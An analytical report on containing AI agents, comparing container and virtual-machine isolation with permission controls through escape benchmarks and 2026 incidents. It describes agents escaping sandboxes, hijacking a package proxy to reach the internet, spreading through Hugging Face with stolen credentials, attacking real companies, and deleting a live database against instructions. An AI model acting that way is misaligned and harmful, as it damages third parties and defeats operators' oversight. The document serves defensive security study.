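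The design should work this way, but Podala Narasimha reports no test of it. His evaluation consists of a table matching threats to controls and four walkthroughs like this one. He did not measure how often attacks succeed or how much the controls slow the work, and he reports no attempt by outsiders to break the design. He proposes later experiments, including switching off each layer in turn to see whether the next one holds.

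His sample admission rule also shows how easily a policy can miss the requests it is meant to control. The rule applies only to service accounts in the agents' own namespace, but requests in his architecture normally reach the control plane from the tool servers, whose accounts are in other namespaces. If an operator copied the sample unchanged, it would have no effect on those requests. His list of components does say that the rules should cover the tool servers, so only the example is at fault. The sample also protects running programs but not the storage volumes that hold their data, so an operator would have to rely on the roles or add another rule to prevent the deletion of a database's volume.

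Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and none deals with mistakes in the policy. There is some evidence that a correct policy works. One system in the survey, which checks each tool call before it runs, reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. Its developers assumed that the attacker could not compromise the checking program.

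### When the agent reaches the machine that enforces the limits

People who want separate kernels point out that an agent may be able to switch off a permission control, or use the credentials behind it, if it escapes onto the machine running the control. Podala Narasimha lists the node's kernel among the trusted components in his architecture, subject to the strength of the chosen runtime, so his permission controls depend partly on the isolation beneath them.

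*Walls Within Walls* (Allclair and Castle, 2019) explains that a Kubernetes pod can have only the permissions and connections its own containers need, whereas a node has those of everything running on it. An intruder on the node gains all of these, as well as the secrets and storage volumes mounted there. An agent that escapes its pod can therefore use the service accounts of all the other pods on its node, as *Getting ahead of the schedule* (2024) also notes. *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation* (Avrahami, 2022) found that in half the setups it covered, escaping a container was by default equivalent to becoming a cluster administrator. Those defaults may have changed, but the general problem remains. In the graph, an escape adds an arrow from the agent to its node, which may lead to more systems than any entry on the allowlist.

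People who put permissions first reply that the controls should run on separate machines. Kubernetes already does this with admission rules, which the control plane enforces. An agent that takes over its node is still bound by these rules if it uses its own service account. But it might use the account of another pod on the node, which a rule written for agents wouldn't cover. Agents therefore need their own nodes, away from pods with powerful permissions.

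Network policies are more exposed, because the networking plugin usually enforces them on the node. After its July incident, OpenAI decided to put high-risk workloads behind two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. It also added controls to stop a compromised workload or service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines as well, so it did not choose permissions over isolation.

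Controls inside a virtual machine are also vulnerable if the agent becomes root there. Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork, but only two operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive an agent gaining root. The proxy that Anthropic added after the file upload runs inside the virtual machine because it can identify the session's requests only from there. It stops an agent that has been misled, but presumably not one that has taken over the virtual machine.

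Hartman says his broker can run on a single workstation with the same trust model as a large installation. This is doubtful because an agent that escapes onto the workstation could attack both the policy program and the key store. If the broker runs on another machine, the agent can attack only the broker's network interface, but a broker that holds many keys attracts attackers of every kind. Hartman cites LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that stores companies' keys for AI services. In March 2026, attackers planted code in its published packages, and the code stole credentials from machines running them.

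The most convenient place to enforce an agent's permissions outside its own host is often the server that runs the service it uses. A repository server can reject pushes to the main branch, and a database server can reject delete requests from the agent's account. An agent that takes over its own host gains no new rights on those servers, unless the host also holds someone else's credentials.

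## Whether agents can break out: the test results

A proxy or network filter on an agent's host works only as long as the agent can't take over that host, so even operators who care most about permissions need to know how often agents can break out. Two tests from 2026 address this question. In SandboxEscapeBench, many models tried to escape from containers with known weaknesses. Artem Dinaburg ran the other test, an experiment with a virtual machine on his own computer.

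### Eighteen containers, each with a weakness

SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues published in March 2026, has 18 tasks. In each, a model works in a container or Kubernetes pod inside a virtual machine, which serves as the host. The researchers put a line of text, called the flag, in a file on the host, and the model succeeds if it submits the exact text. A model that escapes the container or pod is still inside the virtual machine, so it can't reach the researchers' own computers.

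The researchers planted a weakness in every task. Four tasks concern orchestration (how Kubernetes manages containers), eight concern the runtime and its settings, and six concern the host's kernel. Sorting the weaknesses by remedy is more useful for an operator. Eight are configuration mistakes, such as privileged mode or an exposed Docker control socket. The other ten are software flaws made public between 2016 and 2024, which an up-to-date system no longer has.

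The researchers told each model that it was in a container and had to get out, but not which weakness to look for. The model had a command line, usually with root access inside the container, and a network connection. Nobody monitored it or tried to stop it. Each model made five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per attempt.

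In the first results, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18%. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 according to how long a specialist would need. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded every time at levels 1 and 2, where a specialist would need less than half an hour, and 40% of the time at level 3. The paper says that no model solved anything at levels 4 or 5, but its full results list two successes by Opus 4.5 in five attempts at one level 5 task. The researchers may not have counted those escapes because, according to an appendix, Opus 4.5 got out of that container through another old flaw in the same outdated kernel.

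Some of the low scores reflect models stopping early. GPT-5.2 scored 27%, well below the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens. These runs often ended with a statement that the task was impossible or a request for authorization. Such a score is weak evidence that a model can't break out, because a different prompt might make the same model keep going.

### Newer models with forty times the budget

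Within two months, the researchers tested several newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. The table shows the average success rates from the published results, grouped by remedy.

| Model | Token limit | Eight configuration mistakes | Ten published flaws | Tasks solved at least once |
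|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 98% | 10% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 12% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 38% | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 44% | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 90% | 44% | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 98% | 74% | 18 |

The best models of late 2025 could already exploit almost any of the configuration mistakes. Nearly all the later improvement was in exploiting published flaws, which requires a model to recognise that the software is out of date and then make an attack work on that particular machine. Operators therefore now have less time to install a fix.

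The larger token budget explains part of the improvement. Each tenfold increase in tokens raised success by about the same amount. Opus 4.5 would probably have done better with 100 million tokens too, so it's unclear from the table how much of the gain came from the models themselves.

The revised paper reports that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of "samples", its word for single attempts, but the original text gives 49% and the full results give 52%. The 56% is probably the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, which was 10 of 18. If so, it is comparable with Mythos Preview's 100%, which is calculated the same way. The success rate for single attempts rose from about half with Opus 4.5 to 84% with Mythos Preview. The share of tasks solved at least once is more relevant when an attacker can try repeatedly, and the single-attempt rate is more relevant to one session with one agent.

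Mythos Preview failed in 14 attempts, and each time it had broken its own sandbox. The researchers counted every crash as a failure because a crash on a real system would end the attempt and draw attention. That makes sense for measuring escape, but a crash can also do harm. In 18 of the 75 crashes the researchers identified among the newer models, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, which on a company's server would have stopped every other workload too.

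The experts' difficulty ratings were also a poor predictor of Mythos Preview's success rate. It succeeded in 87% of attempts at level 5 but only 30% at level 4. Even if a human specialist would struggle to exploit a flaw, an operator can't assume it is safe to leave unfixed for a while.

### No test of a sound container

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench has a planted weakness, so the benchmark can't show how often a model would escape from a container without one. Marchand and colleagues deliberately left out unknown flaws because a fixed set of known ones lets them compare models fairly. Edera overlooks the planted weaknesses when it says GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 "escaped standard containers about half the time".

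The hardening settings described earlier would remove or block all eight configuration mistakes, and current software fixes the ten flaws, so a hardened and patched container would have had none of these weaknesses. The results are therefore consistent with the view that existing platforms are adequate when configured and patched, although they don't test it. They do show that operators have little room for error, because a leading model will find and exploit a common configuration mistake almost every time.

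Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Their results support this advice mainly because operators often make mistakes and patch late.

While the researchers were building the benchmark, models found four ways out that nobody had intended. Two relied on well-known default login details in the virtual machine software, and two on additional old flaws in kernels that the researchers had left outdated for other tasks. These weaknesses were already public, so exploiting them doesn't show whether a model can find new ones. But specialists building a test of container security overlooked them, so an ordinary operator is likely to overlook more.

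### A virtual machine at three patch levels

In his test for Trail of Bits, Dinaburg planted no weakness. From inside a virtual machine that used QEMU and KVM, GPT-5.6-Cyber had to read a flag file on the host, which ran Debian 12, an older but still supported version of Linux. He updated the software after each result and let the agent continue. He also had it attack Firecracker.

| Software on the host | Where the flaws were | Patch status | Result |
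|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 12, not fully updated | KVM | Public for several weeks | Host locked up |
| Debian 12, fully updated | libslirp | Two flaws repaired by the developers, but not in Debian 12 | Escape |
| Newest QEMU and libslirp, Debian's kernel | QEMU, KVM and libslirp | Three zero-days, and one KVM flaw repaired in newer kernels | Escape |
| Firecracker | Linux kernel | All repaired in newer kernels | Host locked up, no escape |

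Dinaburg counts the first result as an escape, but it would be a failure under SandboxEscapeBench's rules because the host locked up before the agent could read the flag. The agent had used Januscape, the KVM flaw for which Hyunwoo Kim had already published a program that crashes the host. Dinaburg says the agent wrote its own attack and would have made it work with more revision. He may be right, but the crash alone shows little beyond what Kim's program could do.

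The escape from Debian 12 should worry ordinary users most, because Dinaburg had installed every available update. The agent combined two flaws in libslirp, the library that connected the guest to the network. One was a published vulnerability that Debian 12 had not fixed. The developers had fixed the other but had not labelled the change as a security fix.

For the third run, Dinaburg built QEMU and libslirp from their newest source code and left out the features he didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch and abandoned several approaches before it combined four flaws into a reliable escape. Three were zero-days. The fourth was a KVM flaw that Linux's developers had fixed but Debian's kernel still contained, again because nobody had recognised it as a security problem.

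The agent also found four flaws that it didn't use. Careful but ordinary configuration blocked two of them. AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can open, stopped an attack on the host's printing software. A flaw in QEMU's drawing code was out of reach because the virtual machine had no display. The agent eventually found another route.

Edera presents the crash on Firecracker as evidence that a smaller monitor still leaves the host's kernel exposed. The point is fair, but newer kernels already had fixes for every flaw the agent used, so an up-to-date host would have stopped at least those attacks. Dinaburg calls Firecracker a much harder target and thinks the agent might still have escaped with more time.

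### How much one computer can show

A single escape disproves the claim that an ordinary virtual machine will always contain an agent. It does not establish how often agents would succeed or how long they would usually need, because one person tested one model on one computer. The Firecracker result is weaker evidence still. Even when a model fails all five attempts at a SandboxEscapeBench task, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends to 43%.

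Several conditions made the agent's work easier. Dinaburg expected crashes and wanted the agent to survive them, so he started it on the host and let it log in to the guest. He accepted that it might cheat because he could check a finished attack afterwards. On the host, the agent could keep its research notes through every crash, and it may have learned details that are hard to see from inside a guest. Dinaburg also restarted the computer after each lock-up, whereas in a company a frozen server would more likely have ended the session and prompted an investigation.

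He had also turned off the Linux kernel's protections against processor flaws, but this probably made little difference. The agent tried to read the host's memory through the processor but found the method too unreliable, and its final attack didn't use any processor flaws.

How QEMU was confined may matter more. Dinaburg doesn't mention any of the restrictions that QEMU's developers advise placing on its process. With those restrictions, an agent that took over QEMU might have needed another flaw to read the flag. Repeating the test with them would be a fairer test of QEMU.

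### From a repair to a protected machine

Patch lag is the delay between when a fix is written and when it is running on the machines that need it. Dinaburg names eleven flaws from his QEMU and KVM runs, including those the agent didn't use. Developers had already fixed five of them, but his computer didn't have the fixes. Patch lag therefore accounts for the crash in the first run, the escape in the second, and one of the four flaws that allowed the escape in the third.

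Installing updates promptly doesn't help if the distribution hasn't released a fix. After Januscape became public on 6 July, Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that every current version of Talos Linux, a distribution built for Kubernetes nodes, was vulnerable. On 11 July, Arnold listed the fix as pending for all seven Ubuntu releases from 14.04 to 26.04, more than three weeks after Linux's developers had merged it. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) told administrators to check their vendor's list of fixed packages as well as the main kernel's. The university knew of no attacks using the flaw.

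Turning off nested virtualization blocked Januscape in the meantime, but operators can't use this kind of workaround when the flaw is in a feature they need or when they don't know about the flaw.

Maintainers have traditionally shortened the dangerous period with an embargo, in which they tell distributions about a flaw privately and everyone keeps it secret until the repaired packages are ready. *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (Solar Designer, 2026) describes the embargo on a KVM flaw that two Amazon engineers reported. A private list for Linux distributions received the details on 10 March, and the participants agreed to keep them secret until 29 March, longer than the list's usual limit of 14 days.

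An embargo helps only if the flaw stays hidden from attackers until it is disclosed, and maintainers have begun to doubt that it will. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes a colleague who is tempted to give up embargoes for anything a researcher found with a language model, and adds that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of widely used name servers seem to agree. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, the kernel project's guidance is now to treat AI-assisted reports as public, because several researchers often find the same flaw on the same day. The project asks researchers not to publish a working attack.

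QEMU's maintainers have made a similar change. QEMU's *Security Process* says they will generally refuse embargoes because they expect others with automated tools to find the same flaws quickly. They now focus on getting each fix into the development version as fast as possible, and they may publish a minor flaw before they have a fix.

The new approach should get fixes written and published sooner, but it gives distributions less warning. Once a fix is public, an attacker can study it to work out the flaw, and an agent can do this quickly. People who wait for a package may therefore be at greater risk than before, although those who build from the newest source code benefit at once.

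Distributions can also miss a repair altogether. In July 2026 QEMU maintainer Daniel Berrangé, in *[PATCH] docs*, proposed rules for which bugs don't count as security flaws. The rules would usually exclude low-severity flaws, as well as crashes that only a guest's administrator can cause. Low-severity bugs usually wouldn't receive a CVE number, the public identifier that distributions use to track vulnerabilities.

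The rules are reasonable for maintainers with little time, since an administrator who crashes his own virtual machine mostly harms himself. But an agent may be able to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. In each of its two escapes, Dinaburg's agent used a flaw that had been fixed but not labelled, one in libslirp and the other in KVM.

Nobody has promised to fix QEMU by a particular date. Berrangé (2026) wrote in May that its contributors owe no one a guaranteed or timely response, and that customers who need one should get it from the vendors they pay. A company that runs its agents on a free distribution may have no such vendor.

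### Whether maintainers can exhaust the flaws

Some people hope that defenders can find and fix all the flaws, and they expect AI models to help maintainers search first. The Firecracker flaw reported in April 2026, CVE-2026-5747, fits this hope well. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) says the flaw affected only operators who had switched on an optional way of connecting virtual devices. To run code on the host, an attacker would have needed further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. The bulletin names two fixed versions, and GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists no exploitation.

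Edera says an AI model found the flaw, and cites the discovery as proof that flaws are now found faster than they are fixed. AWS thanks Anthropic for the report but doesn't say how Anthropic found the flaw. AWS had the fix ready when it published the bulletin, so this case doesn't support Edera's conclusion. Firecracker is a small program with a wealthy owner, the kind of software for which finding and fixing flaws should work best. Companies that run their own copies still had to upgrade, and those with modified versions had to add the fix themselves.

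The results for KVM are less encouraging. The flaw from Amazon's engineers and Januscape were both in the code that keeps private tables of a guest's memory. GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM flaw could let privileged L1 guest code escape* describes a third flaw in the same code, and a public demonstration of it creates a file on the host as root. Dinaburg's agent also used two KVM flaws, but he gives no identifiers for them, so one might be Zapscape.

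So many discoveries in one place could mean that researchers are working through a limited number of old bugs. Januscape was one, and fixing it removed it for good. The discoveries could also mean that this code is so complicated that researchers will keep finding more. Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* mentions record numbers of kernel vulnerabilities, about 2,000 per release, and credits AI tools. The record would be consistent with either explanation.

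Flaws that let a guest VM escape were still valuable in the summer of 2026. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid $250,000 for one called Januscape. If such rewards fell over several years, escapes might have become easier to find, so prices alone wouldn't show whether defenders were winning.

The maintainers' complaint about repeated discoveries suggests a better measure, the overlap between independent searches. Suppose two teams search the same version of a program independently. One finds 40 flaws and the other finds 50, with 20 in common. The first team has found 40% of the second team's flaws. If it also found about 40% of all the flaws, there are roughly 100 in total (40 × 50 ÷ 20). With only two in common, the estimate would be 1,000.

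Frequent rediscovery therefore suggests that today's tools are searching a limited pool of flaws. But the estimate assumes that the teams search independently, and similar models probably search in similar places. The real total could be much larger, and a better model could find flaws that all current models miss.

Dinaburg's test was also a small trial of looking for flaws before attackers find them. His preview model found six that the maintainers didn't know about. When he published his account, developers had fixed two of them but not the other four, all of which were in QEMU or libslirp. Maintainers seem to be getting better at handling reports. In a later proposal, Berrangé, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, says that QEMU's new process has helped them cope with the volume.

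The evidence so far supports the find-and-fix argument's claim that models can help defenders discover flaws. But repairs to QEMU and much of the Linux kernel don't yet reach users fast enough to support its claim about fixing those flaws.

### An experiment that would settle more of the dispute

A better experiment would give the same agents the same time to attack each of the main designs: a hardened container, gVisor, Kata Containers, Firecracker and a minimal, well-confined QEMU virtual machine. The researchers would test each design with the newest software, with a distribution's current packages and with packages a month old. Comparing these would separate the strength of a design from the effect of patch lag. A few rules would avoid the main weaknesses of the earlier tests:

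- The agent runs inside the sandbox and has no other view of the host.
- The researchers leave the normal processor protections on and plant no flaws.
- A crash ends the attempt, and the researchers record it separately from an escape.
- Each agent also attacks a copy with a known weakness, to show that it is able and willing to try.
- A second team repeats some of the tests on different hardware.

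The researchers would also need many more attempts. If an agent fails every one of many independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below three divided by the number of attempts, so 60 failures would put it below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Testing five designs at three patch levels, with 60 attempts each, would take 900 attempts. At 12 hours per attempt, 100 computers could finish in less than five days. The tokens might cost a lot, but a large AI company or a government institute could probably afford them.

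Testing the find-and-fix argument would take several rounds on a single version of a program. In each round, one model would search for flaws, developers would repair everything it found, and a different model would then try to escape. If escapes took much longer after each round, or stopped, maintainers could hope to exhaust the flaws in that program. If the time hardly changed, operators would have to assume that a capable agent could still find a way out of a fully patched system. Researchers would need to repeat the final round whenever a stronger model appeared, since it might find flaws that earlier models could not.

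## Which controls failed in the incidents of 2026

Real incidents give a better idea than escape tests of which control is likely to fail, because researchers choose the barrier an agent has to get past in a test, while an agent in a real incident takes whichever route it finds first. In 2026 the failure was usually in the network around the agent, a service the agent was allowed to use, or a credential with too many permissions. OpenAI's containers also failed on at least two days in July, but its agents had already reached the internet by another route.

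### A package proxy with a connection to the internet

ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, requires an agent to find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, each run had its own container inside a virtual machine, with separate network controls. The agents had no direct internet access, but they needed software packages. OpenAI therefore let them use a package proxy, according to its blog post. The proxy was a copy of JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Many runs shared one login for it.

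Agents began trying to get online through the proxy two months before the attack. On 8 May, during training, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. It tried to get them through the proxy and failed. By 26 May, other agents had reached the internet this way. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared login and an unknown flaw to become administrators of the proxy.

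OpenAI's monitoring detected some of this activity. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network, and on-call staff traced it to agents using the proxy to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' heavy use took the proxy offline, and responders discovered the administrator-level takeover. They rebuilt the proxy, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the functions they knew to be faulty and reported the flaw to JFrog. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt proxy, using a different, previously unknown flaw.

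The critics who called OpenAI's sandbox sloppy are partly right. No patch existed for the flaw the agents used on 8 July, so installing updates promptly would not have stopped them. But OpenAI knew that agents had already taken over the proxy once, and it put the proxy back into service with its internet connection. According to Willison (2026), the release notes for a new version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. With so many flaws in the product, repairing one was unlikely to make it safe. If OpenAI had preloaded the necessary packages onto a server with no outside connection, taking over that server would not have brought the agents any closer to the internet.

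### Root on the virtual machine, but no way out

On 9 July, an agent became root on the virtual machine that held its container. Later that night, a second agent did the same in a separate run. OpenAI doesn't explain how, but in both cases the container failed to keep the agent inside. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It eventually got out by exploiting the package proxy.

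A separate kernel for each container might have stopped both agents from taking over their virtual machines. It would not have kept them off the internet, because they could contact the proxy from inside their containers, and other agents had used it to get online the day before. The virtual machines seem to have kept agents from reaching the physical computers beneath them, since OpenAI reports no such escape.

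The outbound controls worked even against an agent with full control of its virtual machine. This supports the advice in the permissions section to enforce network limits somewhere the agent can't reach.

The proxy supplied container images as well as packages, and agents got it to store their own image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' image instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

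### A container escape through a published flaw

Ten days later, on 19 July, agents inside a container that ran the proxy found that the machine's Linux kernel had a recently published flaw. They used it to escape the container and become root on the Kubernetes node, from which they could move through the connected systems. People who want separate kernels have long predicted this kind of failure. The same day, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's managed Kubernetes cluster and read 956 secrets from its cloud credential store.

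OpenAI says these events played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. They are still the incident's strongest evidence for better isolation, because an ordinary container on a shared kernel failed and the agents gained a great deal. A kernel update would have stopped this particular escape, and so would a separate kernel, unless the agents had found another flaw to get past it.

But the container that failed belonged to the proxy. On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in that research environment to run in a microVM. The microVMs would not have protected the node if the proxy had stayed in an ordinary container, although OpenAI also removed the proxy. An operator who gives each agent its own kernel should therefore consider doing the same for any service that an agent could take over.

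### How the agents spread through Hugging Face

The agents suspected that Hugging Face held the solutions to their test. Its platform was exposed in much the same way as an agent's sandbox, because its workers, which are programs running in Kubernetes pods, processed datasets that strangers had uploaded. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. The summary describes two faults in the software that loaded the datasets. One gave the agents the secrets stored in a worker's pod, and the other let them run their own code there.

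OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 workers, became root on at least one node and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this happened over a weekend. In *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the Italian company noze counts 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, out of about 17,600 in the whole campaign. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code in one pod to administrator and host-level access in Hugging Face's clusters.

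The agents spread mainly by using existing permissions. A compromised worker's service account could read a secret belonging to the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. An agent with that credential could list about 54 destinations and gain administrator-level access to one cluster. Agents also created a privileged pod in a second cluster, with access to the node's files.

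The extent of this access is not entirely clear. OpenAI's summary describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster. The detailed account calls that access read-only, but a later passage refers to administrator and host-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the agents as OpenAI's, says the intruder moved into "several internal clusters".

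Another agent took a similar route but gained much less access. A cloud server can request temporary credentials from an internal address called its metadata service, and a pod on that server may be able to do the same unless the operator blocks it. The agent obtained a node's credentials this way. It could then read information about the node and a pod on it, but Kubernetes denied its requests for the cluster's secrets and for a wider list of the cluster's contents. The node's identity had narrow permissions, whereas the worker's service account could read a credential that gave access to a whole cluster.

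Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) argues that the agents went from one worker to wide access through a short series of credential reads, none of which required defeating an authentication control. This conclusion is convenient for Delinea, which sells identity security, and it does not cover the agents' first entry, which relied on software faults. It fits OpenAI's account of the later steps well.

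Giving each worker its own kernel would have had a limited effect. The first fault exposed secrets inside the worker's pod, and a separate kernel would have enclosed those secrets along with the worker. An agent became root on a node by using the access it had gained to enter another workload that was already privileged. Privileged workloads often have to run directly on the node because they manage it, so operators usually can't move them into virtual machines.

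Hugging Face closed the faults in its dataset software, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened its Kubernetes admission rules and arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. It did not list a change of container runtime among its repairs. Blocking pods from the metadata service would also be sensible in clusters that still allow them to reach it.

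Some of Hugging Face's defences limited the damage. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and its published packages were clean. The agents proposed a change to a private code repository, but nobody merged it. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to the tests.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reports that the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. The company says a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, but that agents can try many more paths and replace a failed one faster. An unnecessary permission is therefore more likely to matter during an attack, even when reaching it takes several unlikely steps.

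### Modal's isolation held, and the agents didn't need to break it

Between OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's, the agents used a third party's computer as a base for the attack. A customer of Modal, a cloud company that runs other people's code, had published a service there for testing programs. The service ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login.

Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says the company's "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agents' code stayed inside that one customer's container, and no other customer was affected. Bubna, Modal's technology chief, said the same in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) and blamed the customer's code. Modal has an interest in this account, but OpenAI's investigation also describes the agents as working inside the customer's container.

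The agents used that container to pass requests to other services and to run their campaign against Hugging Face. Later they used a stolen key to connect it to Hugging Face's private network, which let them copy source code that the network was supposed to protect. A stronger sandbox at Modal would not have prevented any of this. Requiring a login would have kept the agents out, and restricting the container's outgoing connections would have made it far less useful to them.

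Modal requires authentication for traffic to its sandboxes by default, but customers can turn this off. Modal advises them to restrict who can connect and which outside addresses their code can contact. The case shows that a hosting company can isolate its customers from one another as promised while one of them accidentally helps an attacker.

### Anthropic's open network

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organizations. The six runs affected three organizations, with four runs affecting the same one.

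The agents did not need to escape the test environment to reach the internet, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access. When Claude found real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise and got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

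In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public index, and 15 real systems ran it. The index's security systems removed the package after about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application.

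A separate kernel, or even a separate computer, would have had the same open connection. Someone could have discovered the mistake by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the test began. Anthropic says careful checks of this kind and live monitoring of the logs might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Without those checks, incidents dating back to April went unnoticed until late July, and neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had detected the intrusion.

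The model's own judgement was the last control left, and it was unreliable. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then concluded that it was not. Only the research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these three cases, which it did not design as a comparison.

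### Harm within the agent's permissions

The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 122 test runs with internet access. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. The internet connection was part of the setup, so these actions don't show that a sandbox failed. The 8% figure is a rough measure of how often agents overstep when the network allows it, and it may not apply to office work or ordinary coding.

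The hypervisor did not fail when Claude Cowork, which runs in a virtual machine, uploaded a user's files in the incident described earlier. The user had given the agent access to the workspace containing those files, so a virtual machine with fewer devices would not have prevented the upload either.

An agent can also do damage without an outsider or an open network. The best-known example is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a project belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent already had access to the database for its work. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. That separation is a permission control, and it would have worked whether the agent ran in a container or a virtual machine.

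### OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It wants several independent controls for each security goal, so that defeating one does not weaken the others. The July incident shows why independence is difficult to achieve. The 956 secrets that agents read included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which might have helped an intruder in one system interfere with another.

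The company separates three jobs that a single sandbox had appeared to do: isolating code from its host, limiting the code's network access by other means, and ensuring that the services it uses don't offer a way around either barrier. People who want separate kernels focus on the first job, while those who put permissions first focus on the other two. OpenAI had some measures in place for the first two before July, but the agents reached the internet through a service they used.

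OpenAI also plans to have its own agents regularly attack its research systems. A network that is secure when checked may not stay secure, because several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a path. Such tests would have been useful at Anthropic too, where a single test connection could have revealed the problem.

OpenAI is judging its own failure here, and its emphasis on the agents' capabilities draws attention away from its decisions to let a suspicious run continue and then to resume testing. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and an alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the run.

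### What the published incidents leave out

Most of these incidents happened while AI laboratories were testing how well their models could hack, with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, its production coding software and instructions could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. These are the companies' own claims, but an ordinary coding agent clearly works under different conditions from those in the tests.

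The tests also gave agents an unusual reason to look for workarounds. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through the proxy. But ordinary work can also give agents a reason to look for workarounds. The agent that first tried to get online through the proxy in May was filling in a spreadsheet, and the billing agent could face a similar problem if somebody forgot to give it a file.

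We can't tell from the published cases how often each control fails among all the agents in use. Laboratories keep detailed records of their tests and sometimes publish what they find, but a company whose agent leaks a customer list may never notice or may keep quiet about it.

The risk to virtual machines may also be greater than these incidents suggest. None involved a known escape from a virtual machine to its host, but the agents had easier ways to get what they wanted. If operators close the open connections and narrow the credentials, agents will have more reason to attack the kernel or the virtual machine monitor, and Dinaburg's test suggests that some could succeed.

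The table sorts the events by the control that failed. A "stronger box" means a separate kernel or a smaller virtual machine monitor around the workload.

| Failed control | Event | What held | Would a stronger box have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container isolation | OpenAI agents became root on their parent virtual machines, 9 July | Outbound network controls | Probably, though the agents could still have used the proxy |
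| Container isolation, with a published kernel flaw | Agents escaped from a proxy container to its node, 19 July | No barrier on the node; an alert that day led staff to stop the tests | Yes, if it had surrounded the proxy |
| Shared service | OpenAI agents reached the internet through the package proxy, from 8 July | The block on direct connections | No |
| Software that processed untrusted data | Agents ran code on Hugging Face's workers | Public models and published packages | Not against the first break-in |
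| Credentials with broad permissions | Agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters | The limits on a node's own identity | Very little |
| Login requirement | Agents used a Modal customer's open service | Modal's isolation between customers | No |
| Network configuration | Claude broke into three organizations from test environments | No escape took place; one model stopped by itself | No |
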